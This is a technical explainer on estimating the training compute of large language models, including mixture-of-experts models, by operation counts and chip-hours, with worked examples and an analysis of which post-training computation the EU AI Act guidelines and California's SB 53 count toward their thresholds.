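The table gives 6ND estimates for five MoE models whose developers have published the inputs. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Kimi K3's predecessor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a much smaller model from November 2026.

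| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI 80B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
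| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

With active parameters, all five models are below 10^25 FLOP. With total parameters, four of them would be above it.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches 10^25 depends on the corrections to its 6ND count. The count needs to rise by only 3.1 per cent, and including attention and multi-token prediction raised DeepSeek-V3's count by 17 per cent. DeepSeek used the same multi-token prediction strategy for V4. If V4-Pro's module uses as many parameters per token as V3's, about 1.6 billion, the module alone raises the count to 1.002 × 10^25.

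Attention adds further operations. V4 compresses its keys and values along the sequence before attending to them. Some layers then select only a few of the compressed entries, while others compress more heavily and attend to all of them. As a result, attention takes much less computation than in V3 at long sequence lengths. DeepSeek reports that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as V3.2, an updated version of V3. That figure is of little use for counting training compute, because it describes inference and converts operations to their equivalent in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas a FLOP count treats all precisions equally.

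However, a small attention term would be enough to bring the count to 10^25 FLOP. The published inputs are rounded, and the lowest values that round to 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens give 9.46 × 10^24. Even with those values, a module like V3's and an attention term of 2.5 per cent would bring the count to 10^25. The main doubt is whether the 49 billion includes the input embedding. If it does, and the embedding is as large as V3's, 6ND is nearly 2 per cent too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute is probably slightly above 10^25 FLOP, but the margin is too small to be sure.

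In V4, DeepSeek also replaced the dense blocks in V3's first few layers with MoE layers. These layers use a fixed rule instead of learned scores, assigning each token to experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary. This saves a negligible number of router operations.

AliceAI's training compute is far below 10^25 FLOP, but its developers describe the training stages in enough detail to count the compute more fully. The model has 48 layers, 36 with linear attention and 12 with full attention, and it sends each token to 10 of 512 routed experts and one shared expert. The main run used 17.5 trillion tokens with a context length of 8,000 tokens. Three later stages used 50 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000, 240 billion at a context length of 256,000, and 280 billion for reasoning.

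Suppose the attention width in the 12 full-attention layers equals the hidden size of 2,048, and the reasoning examples fill a context of 128,000 tokens. Causal attention then adds about 7 per cent to 6ND in the main run, but in the 256,000-token stage it takes more than twice as many operations as the weight matrices. Over all four stages, attention raises the count from 3.25 × 10^23 to about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The last three stages use 3 per cent of the tokens and 7 per cent of the compute.

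The number of active parameters is more uncertain, because the developers give it only as "approximately 3B". Any value from 2.5 to 3.5 billion would round to 3 billion, so 6ND could be from 2.7 to 3.8 × 10^23. Rounding matters little for a dense model with 405 billion parameters, but it can be the largest source of error for a very sparse one. A developer can avoid this error by publishing the exact number, as the developers of the Indian-language model did.

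Kimi K3 is larger than any model in the table, but Moonshot AI's model card for it omits the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, 6ND would reach 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2, and 10^26 at 160 trillion. These figures exclude attention compute, which is reduced in K3 because 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention.

### Loss at equal training compute

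Developers accept the extra memory and communication because an MoE model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model trained with the same compute. Researchers often measure a model's sparsity by dividing its number of routed experts by the number each token uses. This ratio is 32 for DeepSeek-V3, 48 for Kimi K2 and 56 for Kimi K3.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the share of inactive parameters and found that the best share depends on constraints such as model size and training compute. Moonshot AI ran similar experiments for Kimi K2 and found that, with compute held constant, adding experts consistently lowered the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025). According to the *Kimi K2* report, a model with a ratio of total to active experts of 48 reached a validation loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute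 than a model with a ratio of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16 and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Each doubling of the ratio saved roughly a fifth of the compute. Moonshot AI stopped at 48 because greater sparsity makes the model more complicated to train and run.

Kimi K3 reaches the same validation loss as K2 with about 2.5 times less compute. Sparsity can explain only part of this gain, because Moonshot AI also changed the attention mechanism and the connections between layers, and retuned the batch size, learning rate, model shape and number of tokens per parameter.

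A comparison of finished models suggests a larger advantage, but it is less controlled. DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. When DeepSeek tested both base models with the same software, V3 scored 87.1 against 84.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems. Llama was slightly better at predicting the next token on the Pile, a collection of varied text, with 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. Zhao and colleagues cite the difference in operations per token as evidence for the MoE design. But DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains some of V3's lead in mathematics. The Pile result is better evidence that a sparse model can come close to a dense one trained with much more compute, though differences in training data affect this result too.

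The advantage also depends on having enough fresh data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and MoE models with about 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, each trained on roughly 20 tokens per active parameter. The largest MoE model has 8.5 billion total parameters. At each size, the dense and MoE models have nearly the same 6ND count, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inactive parameters. The study finds that MoE models overfit more to repeated data, meaning they learn more details of the training texts that do not carry over to new ones. Since D includes repeats, two MoE runs with the same FLOP count can produce models of different quality if one repeated its data more.

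Small experiments on sparsity are also hard to interpret because the vocabulary matrices can make up most of a small model's parameters, a problem that affected the early scaling laws too. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure MoE models, lists parameter counts with and without these matrices. In its smallest model, raising the sparsity from 1 to 64 multiplies the non-embedding parameters by 48, from 0.11 to 5.3 million, but the total including the vocabulary grows only from 9.7 to 15 million. The active count stays at 9.7 million throughout, and nearly all of it is vocabulary. The experts account for so little of this model's compute that its results are weak evidence of the savings to expect in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

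## Checking the count against chips and training time

A second way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

C = G × T × P × U

Here G is the number of chips, T is the seconds they ran, P is the peak FLOP/s of one chip and U is the share of that peak they achieved. A thousand Nvidia H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would perform 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The calculation does not use parameter or token counts, so comparing its result with an operation count can reveal a mistake in either.

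### Finding the inputs

Developers usually publish G and T as a single figure, chip-hours (or GPU-hours), in a model card or technical report. When the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells providers to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

P comes from the chip maker's data sheet and depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Data sheets also list a rate twice as high for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Epoch AI warns that this rate matters only for running finished models. The H100's sparse 16-bit rate is also 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so it is easy to confuse with the 8-bit rate for ordinary matrices.

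U is the hardest input to find. It should be the MFU, which depends on how the developer counts operations. For example, NVIDIA's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 per cent more than 6ND. The difference is consistent with counting the full attention matrix. An estimate that uses a developer's own MFU therefore depends on the developer's counting convention. It still tests whether the published figures for chips, hours and tokens agree, but it is not fully independent of the operation count.

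### Typical utilisation

When a developer doesn't report U, Epoch AI's older guide recommends assuming 30 per cent for large language models, and its current database documentation gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large distributed runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent.

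Recent measurements cover most of that range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56 per cent of the data-sheet peak. It also gives a figure of 70 per cent, but this is relative to the fastest matrix multiplication achievable in practice, so multiplying it by the data-sheet peak would overstate compute by a quarter. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, cites 55.2 per cent for ByteDance's MegaScale system. At the low end, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection.

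These figures describe chips that are busy training. The share of peak over all the reported hours is often lower. It is 6ND divided by the number of operations the chips could perform at peak speed in those hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, has a table with the inputs for Olmo 3.1 and Apertus.

| Model | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak while training | Share over all reported hours, by 6ND |
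|---|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-parameter model on MegaScale | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 55% | |
| Models in *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 H200s | | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1,024 H100s | | 24% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 13% |

Epoch AI's older default utilisation of 30 per cent fits the last column better than the 40 or 50 per cent that an estimator might take from developers' reported MFU. Olmo's chip-hours equal 1,024 chips multiplied by exactly 56 days, so they probably measure calendar time and include every interruption.

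### Lost time

Developers lose chip time when a run crashes, because they have to find the fault, restart and repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that failures wasted 56 per cent of the total time in Meta's training of OPT-175B. For the later Llama 3, Meta reports more than 90 per cent useful time, and ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

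Reflection's figures for Beam show how restarts and lost work affect an estimate. Pre-training occupied 6,144 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, for 21.9 days. The run restarted 103 times, and after each restart the chips typically took 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of normal speed. These slow periods reduced average MFU from 21 to 18 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into work that Reflection kept.

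Applying both the 18 and the 77 per cent gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the two methods agree to within about 8 per cent. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 40 per cent utilisation, would get 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about three times the chip-based figure above and exceeds the EU's threshold.

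### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At full 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the 6ND count of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilisation of 35 per cent. A fuller count by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for attention and a final stage with long sequences, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP and implies 37 per cent.

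Both values are plausible given what Meta measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an MFU of 41 per cent for the main configuration with 16,384 chips. If 90 per cent of the time was useful, the chips averaged 37 per cent of peak over all the hours, and the hardware method gives 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the fuller count almost exactly, but partly by luck, since Meta says only that more than 90 per cent of the time was useful.

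The rows below show how common mistakes would affect the estimate for the same model. Each row changes one input of the calculation that gave 4.05 × 10^25.

| Mistake | Estimate | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Using a monitoring tool's "GPU utilisation", say 98%, as U | 1.1 × 10^26 | U is far above any published MFU |
| Using the sparse or 8-bit peak for 16-bit training | 8.1 × 10^25 | 6ND implies a utilisation of only 17% |
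| Using the 32-bit peak of 495 trillion FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6ND implies 69% |
| Ignoring lost time | 4.5 × 10^25 | The estimate is too high by about the share of time lost |
| Using the 39.3 million hours listed for all three Llama 3.1 models | 5.2 × 10^25 | 6ND implies 27%, well below the measured MFU |
| Taking a 54-day period as the whole run | 2.8 × 10^25 | 6ND implies 50%, above the measured MFU |

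The first mistake is the most serious here, because it would put the estimate of Llama's training compute above California's threshold of 10^26. Monitoring tools usually report the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can still show nearly 100 per cent. The Commission makes this mistake easy by describing U in its formula as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation".

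*The Ghost in the Datacenter* makes the last mistake by describing Llama 3's training as a 54-day run. Meta's paper calls those 54 days a snapshot, during which Meta recorded 466 interruptions. The chip-hours on the model card would take 78 days on 16,384 chips.

Using HFU instead of MFU would make no difference for Llama's main run, because Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without activation checkpointing. In a run with full recomputation, this mistake would make the hardware estimate about a third higher than the operation count.

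Chip-hours can also cover too much work. A cloud bill, for example, includes failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and test runs from its published hours for V3, but many developers don't say what theirs cover.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. Running at their 16-bit peak for that time, the chips would perform 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6ND count of 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP therefore implies 35 per cent utilisation, and the fuller count of 250 billion operations per token implies 39 per cent.

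DeepSeek performed most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. The 6ND count implies a utilisation of 17 per cent of that peak. Either peak gives the right answer if U is measured against the same peak. But combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation typical of 16-bit training, such as 40 per cent, gives 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the 6ND count.

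The close agreement in this case is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the total of 2.664 million chip-hours. The total therefore seems to come from the measured training speed rather than from a log of everything the cluster did. It also fits the 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Zhao and colleagues report. The check confirms that V3's size, token count and DeepSeek's stated speed are consistent, but it can't show how many hours the cluster was idle.

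Even so, the check easily catches the worst mistake in estimating a mixture-of-experts model's compute, which is counting all the parameters instead of only those active for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, counting all 671 billion parameters would imply that the H800s ran at about 630 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

### Model H

The Commission estimates that training "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate assumes 50 per cent utilisation over the 370,000 H100-hours of training.

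Model H's inputs are similar to those of Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in 2024, so the two may be the same model. Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens. If they are the same model, 6ND gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure, and the chips achieved only 5 per cent of their peak.

Several things could contribute to so large a gap:

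- **Utilisation.** The assumed 50 per cent is higher than the whole-run share for any model in the table above. At 20 per cent, the estimate would fall to 2.6 × 10^23, still four times the 6ND count.
- **Distillation.** Meta trained the small model partly to imitate the outputs of two larger ones, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher on all 9 trillion tokens would take another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter teacher would need almost the full peak capacity of the 370,000 hours, so it can't have processed all the tokens in that time. Meta may also have recorded the teachers' hours separately.
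- **Pruning.** Meta made the small model by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Any time spent running the larger network would add chip-hours that 6ND misses when N is 1.23 billion. The original training of the 8B model is not part of the gap, since Meta lists 1.46 million hours for that alone.

Counting attention would add perhaps a fifth to 6ND, far too little to explain the gap. Without Meta's logs, nobody can say how much each of the other causes contributed.

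The difference matters because 6ND alone would put Model H below the 10^23 threshold that it helped to justify. Whether the Commission's "Model B", an image generator, exceeds the threshold depends on the same assumption about utilisation. Its 200,000 A100-hours give 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, but only 9.7 × 10^22 at 45 per cent.

### Verifying a declared figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method. It works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's architecture and data. A cloud provider can also confirm roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long. The main drawback is that chip-hours don't show how the operations were divided among techniques, so the method works badly if the law counts some kinds of computation and excludes others. It also misses computation on chips the developer doesn't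 control, such as when another company's model generates text that the developer buys.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator check a declaration by asking for both estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is very lenient, since they found that the two methods differed by a factor of only about 1.4 on average for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, even the gap between its two estimates would narrowly pass.

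The study also proposes using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This mean is closer to the lower estimate. For example, a developer with a hardware estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and an operation count of 7 × 10^24 would report 9.3 × 10^24 and fall below the European threshold. The Commission did not adopt the proposal in its guidelines.

A developer could falsify both declared estimates so that they agree. Energy records offer a further check, because the AI Act requires providers to document training time and energy consumption. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, which at 700 watts per chip comes to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives roughly 42 gigawatt-hours for the data centre. A much higher electricity bill would suggest undeclared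 chip-hours, although it would not show what the chips were doing.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud billing data and similar records as usable today, but they omit chips that developers own and don't add up work split between providers. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation to get many of these records. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips would be better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Until then, regulators depend mostly on developers' own figures.

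### Which method to trust

If the developer has published the architecture, the active parameters and the number of tokens, the operation count gives the better estimate of the main training run, and the hardware method serves as a check. If the developer has published chip-hours but no token count, only the hardware method gives a direct estimate. For OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, 2.1 million H100-hours at 30 to 50 per cent of peak 16-bit throughput give 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

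The hardware method is much more reliable for a developer with good records than for an outsider, because the developer can use measured utilisation and useful time. It is especially helpful when training involved unusual steps that a simple formula would miss, provided that the law counts all of them.

If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, the estimator should divide the operation count by G × T × P to find the implied utilisation:

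- **Above 100 per cent**, at least one input must be wrong. The most likely causes are total parameters in place of active ones, or hours that cover only part of the run.
- **Between about 60 and 100 per cent**, the estimator should check for a peak rate that is too low, missing hours or an inflated token count.
- **Below about 20 per cent**, the hours may include idle time or other work, the peak may be for the wrong format, or the count may omit a training stage. Beam shows that a low value can also be real.

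If none of this explains the gap, the estimator should report both figures instead of averaging them. If one figure is above a legal threshold and the other is below it, only the developer's logs can be used to determine whether the training run crossed the threshold.

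## Which computation beyond pre-training belongs in the total

Most of the counts so far cover pre-training, the long run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, and they increasingly use other models to produce its training data. Counting this extra computation could change how the law classifies DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 6ND count is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anyone estimating the total needs to know how many operations each stage takes and whether the law includes them.

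*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard order of training as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The model learns to predict the next token in a fixed dataset during the first two stages, and learns from text it generated itself during reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on data such as example conversations or worked solutions, using a much smaller dataset than pre-training. Like pre-training, it takes six operations per active parameter per token.

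Computation beyond pre-training usually adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the compute for pre-training. They assume 9,000 updates, each on 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. They guessed the number of examples per update from the batch size in pre-training. Fine-tuning batches are often much smaller, so the true figure may be lower.

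Some developers freeze most of the model and train only a few small added matrices. A frozen matrix needs no gradients for its weights, so it takes four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Training less than 1 per cent of the parameters therefore saves only about a third of the operations.

Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers, one rated better than the other. A frozen copy of the model also processes each answer to provide a baseline, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the research institute AllenAI trained further. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

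### Generated text

Generating text takes only forward passes, or about two operations per active parameter per token. Long answers take more per token because of attention. In a model of DeepSeek-V3's shape, the weight matrices take 73 billion operations for each generated token. Causal attention adds an average of 10 billion in a text of 4,096 tokens and 82 billion in one of 32,768. For a long chain of reasoning, an estimate of two operations per active parameter can therefore be less than half the actual count.

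Developers use generated text as synthetic training data, and they often discard much of it. If a developer keeps one text in ten, generating each kept token takes 20 operations per active parameter of the model that wrote it, while training a model of the same size on that token takes six. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

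In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each possible next token. Compute is used to train the teacher, run it on the student's training text, and train the student. For each token, running the teacher takes two operations per active parameter of the teacher, and training the student takes six per active parameter of the student. If the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student.

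### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle in which the model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the model writes several answers to each question (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, generates a trillion tokens in this way. Leaving out attention, generation takes 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on every token once takes three times as much, 2.2 × 10^23. The total is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's 6ND count for pre-training.

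Developers may train on only some of the answers. If every answer to a question is right, for example, there is no difference between them for GRPO to use, and the developer can drop them all. The table shows how dropping answers changes the same run.

| Share of generated tokens used in training | Generation | Updates | Total | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.74 × 10^23 | 2.22 × 10^23 | 2.96 × 10^23 | 25% |
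| 33% | 0.74 × 10^23 | 0.74 × 10^23 | 1.48 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.74 × 10^23 | 0.22 × 10^23 | 0.96 × 10^23 | 77% |
| 1% | 0.74 × 10^23 | 0.02 × 10^23 | 0.76 × 10^23 | 97% |

An estimator who knows only how many tokens the developer trained on would miss most of the compute in the last two rows.

Scoring the answers can add more computation. Checking a mathematical answer against the correct one takes almost none, but some developers use a reward model, a separate model trained to grade answers. Many also run a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. Each pass over all the answers by a model of the same size adds another 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the same answers a second time adds 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

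The ratio of generation compute to update compute can be much higher than in the table. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and searched many possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. Language models that search through many partial solutions during training could have a similar ratio.

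Generation usually accounts for a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP. The model produces each answer one token at a time, so chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. An estimate from chip-hours therefore needs a separate, lower utilisation for generation.

### What developers have disclosed

Few developers have published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, and the available figures range from a small fraction of the total to most of it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model in early 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that this reinforcement learning used one fifth as much compute as pre-training. Based on V3's 6ND count, that would be about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from under 20 per cent to 71 per cent.

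SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Its later article *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that scaling up reinforcement learning had become the laboratories' main focus by January 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

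The highest shares come from Cursor, an American company that makes a coding assistant. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that post-training Cursor's Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that, in its launch graphic, Cursor attributed about 85 per cent of the total compute to its own further training and reinforcement learning.

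If that share is in FLOP, Composer 2.5 took far more compute than its base. Moonshot AI developed K2.5 from Kimi K2, whose 6ND count is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If this was 15 per cent of the total, the total was at least 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. An estimate based only on Kimi K2's pre-training would put Composer 2.5 well below the threshold. But the share may be in chip-hours or cost, in which case the total in FLOP could be considerably lower.

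Anthropic gave no separate figure for reinforcement learning in its disclosure about its 2026 Claude models. The same day, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued against using pre-training loss to limit the pace of AI development. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), his argument was that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability.

### The Commission's list

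The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, and a recital says that this includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The European Commission interprets this broadly in its guidelines. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that contributed directly to updating its parameters. The guidelines then deal with specific cases:

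| Computation | Must providers count it? | The Commission's reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes | They update the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Discarded samples also count |
| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes | This covers averaging models and starting from existing weights |
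| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to distinguish from other public data |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No, if purely diagnostic | They do not improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a distillation teacher | No | None given |
| Training reward models and similar auxiliary models | No | None given |
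| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

In the Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts toward the total, because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

This departs from the advice of Erben and colleagues, who recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data. For reused weights, they suggested taking the largest count among the original models instead of the sum. If a developer combined ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, their method would give 10^25 FLOP and the Commission's 10^26.

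For models that do not pose systemic risk, the guidelines use a narrower definition that counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This definition also applies when a provider checks whether a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Compute used to generate synthetic data apparently counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold but not the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

### Gaps in the European rules

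The guidelines exclude the training of a distillation teacher but don't mention its forward passes on the student's training text. The general rule suggests including these passes because they contribute to the student's capabilities. They also resemble the generation of private synthetic data, which the Commission includes. Erben and colleagues recommend counting them, and that seems the better reading. The same problem arises for a reward model, because the guidelines exclude its training but don't mention its forward passes.

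The guidelines are less clear about how to treat the teacher's own training than the list suggests. Elsewhere, the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it names distillation as one reason models are hard to separate. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes the guidelines to mean that a distilled version of a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose, based on the compute of the original. The two passages would be consistent if a company's distilled version of its own model inherits the larger model's classification, but a student of another company's model does not.

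The exclusion also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". In one method Cursor used to train Composer 2.5, the teacher and student were the same model. When the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint into the text, then trained the model without the hint to imitate its own output with the hint. Taken literally, the exclusion would remove that model's earlier training from the count. The Commission can hardly have intended this, since that training directly updated the model's parameters.

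Merging and distillation can also produce similar models with very different counts. DeepSeek trained V4 to imitate its specialist models, so the specialists' separate training need not count under the exclusion for teachers, but all of it would count if DeepSeek had averaged their weights instead. The final imitation stage counts whether or not the specialists' training does. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and about a trillion tokens of imitation training would be enough to raise its 6ND count to 10^25.

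Two other distinctions depend on the developer's records or choices. The compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but the compute used in a failed experiment in generating synthetic data does not, so a developer has some freedom to call a rejected batch an experiment. The exemption for public data might also let a developer lower its count by publishing the data it generated, because the guidelines don't specify whether the data must already be public when training starts.

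### California's wording

According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic.

This wording explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, which the Commission's list covers only through its general rule. It does not mention synthetic data, distillation, merged weights or reward models. A developer could argue that generating a dataset is preparation for the training run, not part of it. Generating answers during reinforcement learning is harder to exclude, because the method requires them.

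The meaning of "original training run" is also unclear when a company starts from someone else's weights. For Composer 2.5, it could mean Moonshot AI's pre-training of the Kimi model or only the training that Cursor did. Cursor's part was apparently much larger, so the difference would be small here, but it would be large for a company that only lightly fine-tuned the model.

### One model under both laws

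Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, some of them private synthetic data. A model with 200 billion active parameters generated 4 trillion tokens to make this data, and the developer discarded many of them. The developer then distills a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters into the new model, using a further 1 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes the new model on 50 billion. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 3 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them, while a reward model with 20 billion parameters processes all 3 trillion.

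The table ignores attention and assumes round figures for the last three rows.

| Computation | 10^24 FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.60 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training on the teacher's outputs | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher's forward passes | 0.80 | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
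| Reinforcement learning, generation | 0.60 | Yes | Probably |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model's forward passes | 0.12 | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 40 | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 | No | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | 2 | No | Not mentioned |

The rows marked "Yes" for the EU add up to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and those marked "Yes" or "Probably" for SB 53 add up to 9.0 × 10^24. The European total is 18 per cent higher, entirely because it includes the synthetic data. Adding the forward passes of the teacher and the reward model would raise it to 1.16 × 10^25. A broad reading of SB 53 that treated all data generation and scoring as part of training would give the same figure. A very narrow reading that left out generation in reinforcement learning would give 8.4 × 10^24.

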